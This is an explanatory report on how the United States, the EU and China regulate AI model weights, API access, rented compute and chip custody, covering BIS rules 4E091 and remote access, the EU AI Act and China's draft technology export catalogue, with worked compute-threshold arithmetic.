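# How the United States, the European Union and China govern AI model weights, cloud access and custody of compute

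## Weights, hosted models, rented compute and chips: what a government can control

Developers train advanced AI models on large clusters of specialised chips. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has that file and enough hardware can run the model. An organisation that wants the capability can hold the file, send questions to a model another company runs, rent computing power to train or run its own model, or possess the chips. A government that wants to limit or steer the spread of advanced AI can act at any of these four points.

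The United States, the European Union and China have chosen to control different things. The United States relies mainly on export controls run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. These mostly cover chips. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a new rule that has extended them since 19 November 2026 to chips bound for foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The EU regulates the models that companies offer on its market, wherever those companies are based. China licenses the export of listed technologies and has separate rules for AI services aimed at its own public. In October 2026 it proposed adding the weights of large models to the licensed list. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*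 (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the additions as a proposal.

### Holding the weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Mondaq (2025), which republishes law firms' commentary, describes them as parameters that help determine a model's response to its inputs. To run a model, a computer turns the input into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, using a program that is short compared with the weight file. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without permission and can train it further, including to remove the refusals its developer trained into it.

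Exporting model weights means sending a file over a network or on a drive. A developer that delivers the file to a customer under a licence can later end the licence, sue, and withhold the next version, but none of that deletes the customer's copy. The Beijing law firm JT&N, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis of China's proposed controls, points out that a foreign customer who receives weights under licence can run the model independently, and that this can count as a technology export under Chinese law even though the developer still owns the intellectual property.

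An open-weight model is a model whose weights anyone may download. It is not fully open source, because its training data, preprocessing pipelines and training code stay private, as ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes. But the weights are the part that runs, and publishing them is the only step on any of the four routes that nobody can even partly reverse. Taking down the original page stops further downloads from it, but copies remain on machines that the developer cannot identify, in countries whose courts may not intervene. Officials seem to have accepted this. BIS introduced a US control on weights in January 2025 and repealed it in November 2026, and that control left out every model whose weights were already published. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, from Global Times, reports that China's draft does much the same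 for technology already in the public domain.

(The file alone is not quite the capability, at least for the largest models. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters takes up 2.4 terabytes at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H100, the chip that serves as the usual reference point, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 30 of them would be needed just to hold the model. Small models run on a laptop.)

### Querying a hosted model

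A hosted model is one that people use through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) while its weights stay with the provider. A foreign customer sends prompts across the border and gets answers back but, as JT&N stress, cannot deploy the model independently.

The provider can therefore cut off access at any time by suspending an account, blocking a country or retiring the model, and a government with authority over the provider can order it to do so. In June 2026 the US government issued such an order, a directive that barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models of the US developer Anthropic. A weekly trade bulletin from a municipal agency in Shenzhen, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), listed the ban in its 22 June issue and the ban's withdrawal in its 6 July issue. A directive like this could not cut foreigners off from a model whose weights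 they already held.

However, answers already delivered cannot be recalled. That may matter little for a translated email, but it matters more for working attack code, or for a few million question-and-answer pairs that a competitor uses to train its own model (developers call this distillation).

Where the provider keeps the weights also matters. A provider may copy its model to servers abroad to give customers there faster responses. Nothing else changes for the customers, but the weights have crossed a border, and if a third party owns the servers, it physically controls the machines that hold them. This is fairly common. For example, Z.AI, a Chinese developer, offers its models through Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

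### Renting compute

Compute means computing power. A company that rents it sends its own code and data to someone else's data centre, trains or runs a model there, and downloads the results, all without moving any chips. For some years this made renting attractive to Chinese companies, which could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips but, according to the National Law Review (2026), appeared to be free to rent time on them in data centres outside China. Export law applies to exports, and chips in a US data centre have never left the country. On the National Law Review's reading, the November 2026 rule therefore does not by its terms cover compute rented from a facility inside the United States.

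The data centre's operator can end the rental at any moment, but the effect depends on what the customer was doing. A customer running a chatbot on the rented chips loses the service the same day, while one that has finished training a model and downloaded the weights can still run it wherever it finds hardware. The problems with recalling weights described above then apply. A government that wants to prevent this has to act before the training run ends, which in practice means knowing who the customer is when the contract starts.

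### Possessing chips

Chips are physical goods that pass through customs, sit in a particular building and draw a noticeable amount of electricity, and an inspector can count them. This makes them easier to control than a file until they are delivered. After that, the exporting government can refuse further sales and threaten penalties, but only the state where the chips are located can send someone to seize them, and seizure would not undo the computation they had already performed.

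Compute custody means physical possession of AI chips and operational control over them, which different parties may hold. An investor might own servers that a second company houses in its building, while a tenant on another continent holds the passwords and decides what runs. A rule about shipment applies to the first transfer of the chips but not to the tenant's remote use of them.

BIS has tried to close this gap with conditions that still apply after the sale. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator starts using them for restricted customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). An earlier measure, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), opened certain chip sales to China to case-by-case review. One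 condition, as printed in the Federal Register, is that the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS enforces these legal obligations through the threat of penalties and, unlike a model's host, cannot cut off access itself.

### Measuring a model in FLOP

Laws that single out "advanced" models need a number, and the usual one is the amount of computation that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common approximation is

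training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the weights, counted one by one, and tokens are the fragments of text (often a short word or part of a longer one) on which the model trains. The 6 has a simple origin. To process a token, the model multiplies each weight by something and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much, or four more.

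A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into many sub-networks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. Most of the parameters are not used for any given token, so the formula should count only the *active* parameters.

Take Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By Alibaba's naming convention it has 2.4 trillion parameters in total, of which 95 billion are active for each token. Suppose that it trained on 40 trillion tokens (an assumption, chosen for the arithmetic). Then:

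6 × (95 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Using the total parameter count instead of the active one would give 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 25 times too high. The error would have legal consequences, because the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP and China's draft catalogue has a compute threshold of 10^26. On the assumed figures, the model is above the EU threshold and well below the Chinese one, but the error would put it above both. The correct result is at least plausible in size, since ChinaTalk, drawing on estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, put the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP and found no released Chinese model above 10^26 as of 20 October 2026.

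ChinaTalk argues that training compute understates what mixture-of-experts models can do, and that this matters most for China, where developers short of chips favour the design. The Chinese draft also counts total parameters, with a threshold of 2 trillion, which Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B does exceed. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, and one could stay below the threshold by settling on 1.9 trillion. Both numbers are proxies for capability, and they appeal mainly because a regulator can check them without testing the model.

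### Measuring a chip in TPP

For chips, US law uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate is the multiply-and-add step described above. The rate is measured in trillions of these steps per second, and the factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles.

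At 16 bits, an H100 in its server version can perform at most about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. Twice that is 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, the figure that the National Law Review gives for the chip. At 8 bits the H100 runs twice as fast and each number is half as long, so the answer is again 15,832. Multiplying by the bit length is there for exactly this purpose: a manufacturer cannot change a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision. (Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, for models in which half of the weights are zero. The 15,832 leaves that shortcut out.)

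In October 2023 BIS set one of its main control thresholds at a TPP of 4,800, as Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) reports. The H100's TPP is more than three times that, and that of Nvidia's later B200 is about 36,000. TPP does not account for memory, which often determines how fast a large model runs. BIS addressed memory chips separately in December 2024.

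Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. The remote-access rule, for instance, starts at 12 million, which 758 H100s just exceed. TPP measures speed and FLOP measures a quantity of work, so what a group of chips can train depends on how long it runs. If 758 H100s sustained 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. They would need about two and a half years for the training run in the example above, and more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Eight-bit arithmetic might halve these times. The rule's limit is therefore far below what a developer would want to train a frontier model from scratch, but a group of chips under the limit is still quite useful for adapting or running an existing model.

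### US export law

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to goods, software and technology "subject to the EAR", which includes more than exports from the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* lists items of US origin, foreign-made items with more than a minimal share of US content, and certain foreign products of US technology or equipment. It explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore claim authority over an item made entirely abroad, with no US parts, because a machine of American design helped to make it. Nearly all advanced AI chips fall under the EAR on at least one of these grounds.

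An exporter finds the item's number on BIS's control list and checks whether items with that number need a licence for the destination. If they do and no exception is available, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a stated policy ranging from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. Many of the chip rules depend on Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran.

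An end-use control instead requires a licence because of how an item will be used, whatever the item is and wherever it goes. The October 2022 chip rules already applied this kind of control to exports of unlisted items, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* (2022). The requirement typically applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking about the use.

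A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* includes in its definition of "export". BIS's *Deemed Exports* treats the release as an export to the person's country of nationality. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons are exempt. The definition of a release, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, covers inspection that "reveals" technology or source code and oral or written exchanges of it, so the person must actually learn something controlled. Accordingly, the University of Pittsburgh's compliance guidance, *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*, which cites an older numbering of the rules, says that a foreigner in the United States may operate a controlled device without a licence but may need one to see its source code. By analogy, a foreign engineer who reads a developer's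 controlled code receives a deemed export, but a foreign customer who only queries the finished model probably does not.

The latest BIS rule, as Holland & Knight quote it, is meant to stop some foreign actors from using "advanced computing power based on U.S. technology" against US national security and foreign policy interests. The stated grounds for the 2022 and 2023 rules were military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses in China. Jake Sullivan, then national security advisor, said more bluntly in 2022 that in chips and similar foundational technologies "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Unlike denying a rival specific weapons, staying ahead of it in general is an aim with no obvious stopping point.

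### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), a provider takes on duties when it places a general-purpose model on the Union market. This means first supplying the model there for distribution or use in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge. The duties apply wherever the provider is based and whether it offers the model as a download or through an API. Providers of the most capable models have additional duties on systemic risk.

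Article 1 of the EU AI Act states that its purpose is to improve the internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. It does not mention rivals or technological leads. The Act requires no licence to send a model out of the Union (a separate regulation covers exports of dual-use goods and technology), and it does not regulate who may own chips. The European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. That could work for a hosted model, but if the weights are open, the provider could take down its own download page without removing the copies others had already downloaded.

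### China's Foreign Trade Law and internet rules

China controls outward technology transfers under the Foreign Trade Law, which covers trade in technology as well as in goods and services. Under that law, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep a catalogue of technologies. Companies may not export those on the prohibited list, need a licence for those on the restricted list, and may export everything else without a licence after registering the contract. Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* dates the catalogue to 2001, with revisions in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025. The catalogue is separate from China's dual-use export controls, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes. For AI models, MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*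 (2026) reprints MOFCOM's explanation of the October draft, which says the controls would apply to installing a restricted model on servers abroad but not to answering foreign customers through an API.

The 2022 purpose clause of the Foreign Trade Law covered opening up, orderly trade and the market economy. The revision in force since 1 March 2026 adds safeguarding national sovereignty, security and development interests. Wei (2025) compares the two texts in *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)*. MOFCOM says the AI entries in the draft are meant to keep the technology "safe and controllable", prevent its misuse against critical infrastructure and defence systems, and encourage open source. It also says the revision is not directed at any particular country. ChinaTalk is sceptical, and describes the catalogue of recent years as a list of technologies that the rest of the world depends on and that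 Beijing can therefore use as leverage. The two accounts are compatible because a licence requirement can serve either purpose. Only the pattern of approvals and refusals would show which one dominates.

China governs domestic use through internet regulation. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public inside China, but not to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public there. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures' stated aims are the healthy development of generative AI and the protection of national security, the public interest and citizens' rights.

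One model can fall under Chinese, EU and US rules at once. Suppose a Chinese company uses servers in Beijing to run a model large enough to be covered by the draft catalogue, and sells API access to customers in Paris. According to MOFCOM, the company is not exporting technology, but under the AI Act it has placed a model on the EU market. If it then moves the model to its own servers in Frankfurt to reduce latency, it would need a Chinese export licence once the draft takes effect, probably one that MOFCOM grants automatically. If it rents those servers instead, and they contain Nvidia chips, US law requires whoever supplies the data centre to ask how much computing power goes to Chinese companies.

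## The US licence for exporting model weights and its repeal

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the first US export control on model weights. The control was a small part of a long rule about chips, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. The rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models to BIS's control list as entry 4E091. BIS never enforced the control and repealed it on 19 November 2026. It remains the only detailed US plan for how a general licence for weights might operate.

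### Which models and which customers

4E091 applied to the closed weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, the same threshold that China's draft catalogue now uses. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, later training counted towards the total, so a model first trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 2 × 10^25 exceeded the threshold. The entry did not necessarily cover the code around the weights. In January 2025 BIS did not believe that any existing model met the criteria, but it expected the most advanced models to meet them soon.

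An exporter of covered weights needed authorisation for every country in the world. Whether it could get one depended mainly on where the recipient, or the recipient's ultimate parent, had its headquarters. The operative text, which one archive carries as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists 19 destinations: the United States itself, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU member states. Exporters did not normally have to apply for a licence to supply companies from these places. An exception let them send the weights anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5, provided that the facility storing them met strict security standards. For recipients from anywhere else, BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial. (The rule's presumption of approval for allies concerned chips.)

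Countries such as Brazil, India and Poland could each import chips with up to 790 million TPP over three years, roughly 50,000 H100s, under a presumption of approval. But for model weights, their companies faced the same presumption of denial as companies from China. The rule was presumably stricter on weights because a file is harder to track than a chip.

The control did not require a deemed-export licence for foreign nationals on the permanent staff of a company from a listed country, so a Chinese engineer permanently employed by a US developer could work with its weights without one. It also did not stop foreigners from using hosted models. In its conditions for approved data centres abroad, BIS expressly left API access unrestricted and said it would restrict that access only if it put equivalent limits on computing resources in the United States.

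4E091 also applied to model weights produced abroad on US chips. BIS relied on a foreign-direct-product rule, its usual basis for claiming jurisdiction over items made abroad with US technology. It adapted a formula written for factories, treating the data centre as the plant, its chips and computers as the major components, and the weights as the product. If the hardware was subject to US controls, so was any covered model produced on it, wherever the model went next. Fine-tuning a model on such hardware, or quantising it (storing each weight with fewer bits), was enough to bring it under the rule.

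Suppose a French company had trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in Paris and wanted to deliver the weights to a Polish bank. France was on the list and Poland was not, so the company would have needed a US licence to send its own model to another EU member state, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

### The exclusions

BIS did not want to control weights when an equally good model was free to download. An exporter could work out whether 4E091 covered a model as follows:

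1. Add up all the operations used in training, including any fine-tuning. If the total is below 10^26, the entry does not apply.
2. Check whether the weights are "published" in the sense of US export law, which covers many open-weight models, depending on their licence terms. If they are, the entry does not apply, however much computation went into them.
3. If the model is a closed version of somebody else's published model, compare the additional training with two figures: 10^25 operations, and 10% of the original training. If it is no more than the larger figure, the entry does not apply.
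4. Take the most capable published model, judged across widely used benchmarks, and estimate how many operations it takes to train a model that good. If the closed model took fewer, the entry does not apply.

Because the rule excluded published weights, a developer needed permission to send a model to one bank in Warsaw but could post the same file for anyone to download, including in China, without permission. BIS intended this and added to its data-centre conditions that nothing in them should "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights". The option may have mattered less in practice than it seems, because a company that has spent heavily on a closed model has good commercial reasons not to give it away.

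The comparison with the best published model had the largest potential effect, because it made the threshold move. If N is the number of operations needed to match that model, the line for an ordinary closed model was

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and N

Suppose a US developer has two closed models, trained with 2 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26 operations, and N is 5 × 10^25. The threshold is then 10^26, so both models need a licence. If another company, in any country, publishes a stronger model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold rises to 4 × 10^26. From that day the developer can export the smaller model without a licence under 4E091, even though neither the developer nor BIS has done anything. The larger model still needs a licence.

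A start-up might then download the newly published model, train it further and keep the result closed. Assuming that the original also took 4 × 10^26 operations, 10% of its training is 4 × 10^25. With 3 × 10^25 additional operations the start-up's version is free of the control, and with 6 × 10^25 it is not. (The alternative figure of 10^25 hardly ever mattered. It was the larger of the two only for originals below 10^26, and for originals below 9 × 10^25 the fine-tuned total could not reach 10^26 anyway.)

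The word "needed" is ambiguous. The strong new release could be an efficient mixture-of-experts model that took only 2.3 × 10^25 operations to train, like the Alibaba model in the earlier example, but equals the developer's larger closed model on benchmarks. If N means the operations used to train the published model, the threshold stays at 10^26 and the release exempts no more closed models from the licence requirement. A customer in Brazil could then download a model as good as the closed one, for which BIS would presumptively refuse a licence. If N means the operations a typical developer would need to do as well, the threshold rises to perhaps 8 × 10^26. The first reading makes the exclusion depend on how much computation open developers waste, which cannot have been the intention, but the second requires an estimate on which experts would differ. Developers could classify their own models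 or ask BIS for confirmation, and the provision on such requests refers to "widely used benchmarks" without naming any.

### The arguments over the control

In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew on assessments by the US intelligence community and the Department of Homeland Security. It argued that advanced models could support military and intelligence work, cyber operations and mass surveillance. It was also concerned that a model trained on chemical or biological data might give protocols to people without expertise and help them when something went wrong, which would remove one of the main obstacles to making chemical or biological weapons.

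Another argument for controlling weights is that chip controls are largely meant to stop a country from training powerful models, and they lose much of their point if someone can give that country a finished model. BIS addressed this risk in the diffusion rule, which warned cloud companies that if they helped to train a covered model for a customer from outside the listed countries, the weights were likely to cross a border "due to their digital nature". The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, and if so to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

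Critics can argue that open models make the control futile, because anyone refused a closed model can download a slightly weaker open one. BIS largely accepted this point in the exclusions, which left it controlling only closed models more capable than the best open ones. The value of the control therefore depended on how wide that gap was and how long it lasted. If open models trail by nine months, a licence requirement delays access to a given level of capability by at most about nine months. That delay might be useful for a model that can find and exploit software flaws, because defenders can use the time to fix them. It is much less useful against a state that is patiently building up its own industry. A single strong open release by a developer outside US control could also close the gap suddenly.

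Training compute is also only a proxy for capability, as the mixture-of-experts example shows. A compute threshold can be applied without testing the model first, which is a good defence of it if it only decides which models to examine more closely. Under 4E091, however, exceeding the threshold triggered a presumption of denial for exports outside the listed countries, whether or not the particular model was dangerous. A model trained above the threshold to write advertising copy would have needed the same licence as one that could plan a cyberattack.

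The most politically influential objection came from countries that the rule placed in the middle tier. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, the European Commission said the rule would have harmed US relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule had signalled to 120 countries that they might not be able to rely on the United States for AI. Nvidia and AMD warned that buyers would turn to China. But some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*.

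Most of these complaints were about chips. On weights, a defender of the rule could reply that customers in the middle tier lost custody of the most advanced models but could still query them through an API. This is a fairly good answer for a Polish bank that wants to use an American model, but not for the French company in the earlier example, which would have had to ask Washington about its own model.

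### Non-enforcement and repeal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) lists the reasons BIS gave, none of which is specific to weights: burdens on industry, damage to innovation, and tension with trading partners.

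4E091 stayed in the regulations for the next eighteen months. A company that exported covered weights in that period was relying on a press release, which officials could have withdrawn more easily than a regulation. The law firm Pillsbury says companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. Work on a replacement concentrated on hardware. In early 2026 Commerce circulated a draft rule on chip shipments within the government and then dropped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

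The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the control on weights in its remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule rescinds the worldwide licence requirement for chips and the "other regulatory changes" that the diffusion rule had made. Holland & Knight confirm that these changes include 4E091, the foreign-direct-product rule for weights and the exception for companies from listed countries. In its summary of the rule, BIS gives no separate reason for dropping the control on weights.

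### What can still reach a weights file

Since 19 November 2026, no entry on the BIS list has covered the weights of advanced models as such. Some US export rules still apply to these weights after the repeal, and which ones apply depends on the kind of model.

Closed weights of US origin probably still count as technology subject to the Export Administration Regulations, in the residual category for items that the control list does not name. Exporting them can still need a licence if they are going to an embargoed country such as Iran, to a blacklisted company, or for a prohibited use such as work on weapons of mass destruction. A US developer would therefore need a licence to knowingly sell a closed model to a Chinese missile institute. It apparently would not need one to sell the same model to an ordinary Chinese retailer, although it would need one to send that retailer the chips to run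 it.

The US now has less control over closed weights trained abroad, because using American chips no longer makes the resulting model a US-regulated item. The French company can therefore send its model to Poland without a US licence. The regulations do not cover published weights at all, so even the rules on prohibited uses do not apply to the file.

The remote-access rule affects some models indirectly, through a licence requirement for chips. Holland & Knight report that this requirement can apply when a data centre abroad rents computing power to a customer who trains models for Chinese companies or provides models to them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the same reading. A Singaporean developer that rents enough capacity and delivers the finished weights to a client in Shanghai could create a licensing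 problem for whoever supplies the data centre. Because the requirement applies to the hardware, it gives BIS no control over the weights once the client has them.

It is hard to say how much the United States gave up by repealing 4E091. Its leading closed developers mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights, which 4E091 would still have allowed. In June 2026, although 4E091 was still on the books, the government issued a directive about who could use two Claude models to keep foreign nationals from using them.

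## China's draft licence for exporting model weights

China proposed a licence requirement for exporting model weights a month before the United States repealed its own. MOFCOM published Announcement 48 (2026) with the Ministry of Science and Technology on 16 October. It would add 40 entries to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twelve of the additions concern solar power, five biomedicine and 23 AI. JT&N count six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries.

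None of these additions is law yet. The public could comment until 15 November, and China does not seem to have adopted a final catalogue by early December. The latest evidence for this is weak, because Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's article of 3 December describes the consultation in the present tense, and the firm may have written it before the consultation closed.

The list covers weights under its entries on large models, but it extends well beyond those models. One of the AI bans covers tools that write malicious code and keep altering it to escape detection, if they perform well enough to threaten critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Another covers high-performance agents (AI systems that plan tasks and carry them out with other software) for use in the same settings. Vulnerability discovery, which defenders need as much as attackers do, would require a licence.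 According to Akin, so would deepfake detectors with at least 98% accuracy and recall. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that designs for stacked AI chips and flash memory would also require one.

### The registration duty

From the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone who exports a technology on the draft list must first register the export on MOFCOM's online platform. This includes exports that had begun by 16 October but were not complete. A developer that had promised a foreign customer every new version of a model for three years would presumably have to register the deliveries still outstanding.

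A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses one for use abroad. It must also register if the owner or "actual controller" of technology in China becomes a foreign entity, and in any other case that MOFCOM specifies. On the form, the company must state who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much the export is worth. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

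JT&N stress that registration is not a licence. So even technologies MOFCOM proposes to ban can apparently leave China for now once the exporter has registered them, unless the existing catalogue or another law prevents it. MOFCOM says it wants to learn what companies are exporting and guard against risks in the meantime. ChinaTalk found no interim registration in any earlier revision of the catalogue, and similarly thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license.

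The exact scope of the duty is unclear. The form has a field for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects is meant for open releases and for code that a company shares within its own group. At least two developers seem to have treated open releases as covered. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) relays a 22 October post from a social-media account of China's state broadcaster. According to the post, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and since completed open releases and overseas licensing. The broadcaster had an obvious interest in advertising a smooth start, but if the post is accurate, both companies completed registration within six days of the announcement.

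### Three tests for large models

The core technology of a large model would need an export licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is at a "global leading" level, which means a place in the global top ten.

By Epoch AI's estimates, no released Chinese model meets the compute test. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which has 95 billion active parameters, would have needed about 175 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The same threshold appears in the repealed US entry 4E091 and in California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, so MOFCOM, which says it consulted international practice, may have borrowed it.

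Four Chinese models met the size test by 20 October, according to the Epoch AI data that ChinaTalk cites. They are Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had no models above 2 trillion parameters, but all had some near or above 1 trillion. The size threshold may soon look low, because Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times.

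The size test depends on counting all the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model. If MOFCOM counted only active parameters, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B would fall short of the threshold by a factor of about 20. ChinaTalk defends the total as a much better guide than training compute to what Chinese developers can do. One could object that the total overstates such models, because the idle parameters contribute nothing to a particular token. But each test catches some models that the other misses. A model with 1.5 trillion parameters, all of them active, would be under the size threshold, but training it on 40 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to meet the compute test. A mixture-of-experts model with slightly under 2 trillion parameters can meet neither test, and several Chinese developers already build models of roughly this kind.

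The ranking test could catch those models, but it is much vaguer. A model qualifies if "mainstream" testing organisations or large industrial platforms, Chinese or foreign, rank it in the top ten for overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. The draft does not name a ranking body, and existing rankings use different tests and often disagree. A fairly weak model could qualify because many people use it, and a small one because its developer trained it cheaply. Improving a model's safety could also make it subject to the licence requirement.

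The ranking test also makes a model's legal status depend on its competitors. Suppose a model is ninth on the only list that counts when its developer signs a contract with a customer in Jakarta. If two stronger American models come out before delivery, it drops to eleventh and no longer needs a licence. If the list's operators then change their scoring, it may need one again. This uncertainty is a problem for companies, which have to classify their own technology. But a ranking, unlike a fixed threshold, stays current as models improve. MOFCOM could reduce the uncertainty by naming the lists and setting the date on which a model's position counts.

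(DeepSeek's registration in October might be an early sign of how companies read this test. DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters at the time, on ChinaTalk's count, so if it considered registration compulsory, the ranking test is the likeliest reason. It may also have registered just to be safe.)

If a model meets any of the tests, the entry would cover its weights, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), underlying source code, architecture design, and methods for optimising training and speeding up inference. JT&N warn that a company can export controlled technology by sending just one of these. An engineer in Hangzhou who shares code for faster inference with a colleague at the Singapore subsidiary might therefore need a licence, even if the model never leaves China.

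### Models trained on "core" or "important" data

Two other entries depend on a model's training data, whatever the model's size. Chinese law grades data by the harm a leak or misuse could do. The cyberspace regulator broadly defines "important data" as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. "Core data" is a narrower and more sensitive class. Under the draft, companies could not export a large model trained on core data, and would need a licence to export one trained on important data.

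Under these entries, a developer that trains a model on important data in China may need a licence to send the weights to a foreign customer, even if the data stay in the country. This makes some sense, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them when prompted.

JT&N describe two exceptions for important data. The first is for data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. The second applies if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the data used and did not substantially improve the model's ability to help develop core technology in the field concerned. For the second exception, the developer must also have taken the necessary security measures, and the model's output must not reproduce the data.

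The 0.1% limit is less strict than it looks. If the share refers to tokens, a model trained on 40 trillion of them could include 40 billion tokens of important data, or about 400,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. The condition on research ability is probably harder to meet, because developers usually add specialised data to make a model better at that specialty. A model that qualifies for an exception would still need a licence if it had 2 trillion parameters or met one of the other tests above.

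Press accounts differ on how the data tests and the tests for large models fit together. The Straits Times wrote of models trained on important data "and containing at least 2 trillion parameters", which suggests that a model must meet both. JT&N and *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) treat them as separate grounds for control. This reading fits the structure better, since exceptions for 0.1% of the data would be of little use to a developer whose model was covered by the size test anyway.

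### One model, six ways to reach a foreign user

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has trained a new model with 3 trillion parameters, using no core or important data, and has not published it. The size test alone would make its weights a restricted technology. Whether the developer would need a licence depends on how it delivers the model. The table is based on MOFCOM's published answers, which ITHome reprints, and JT&N's analysis of them. All of this describes the proposed rules, not the law in force.

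| Delivery | Who holds the weights abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| API, app or website run from China | Nobody | Outside the control |
| Copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | The developer | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Copy on a foreign-owned server | A customer or cloud company | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| First open release | Anyone | Export, with an automatic licence available |
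| Further copies of weights already public | Anyone | Excluded |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | The user | Outside the control |

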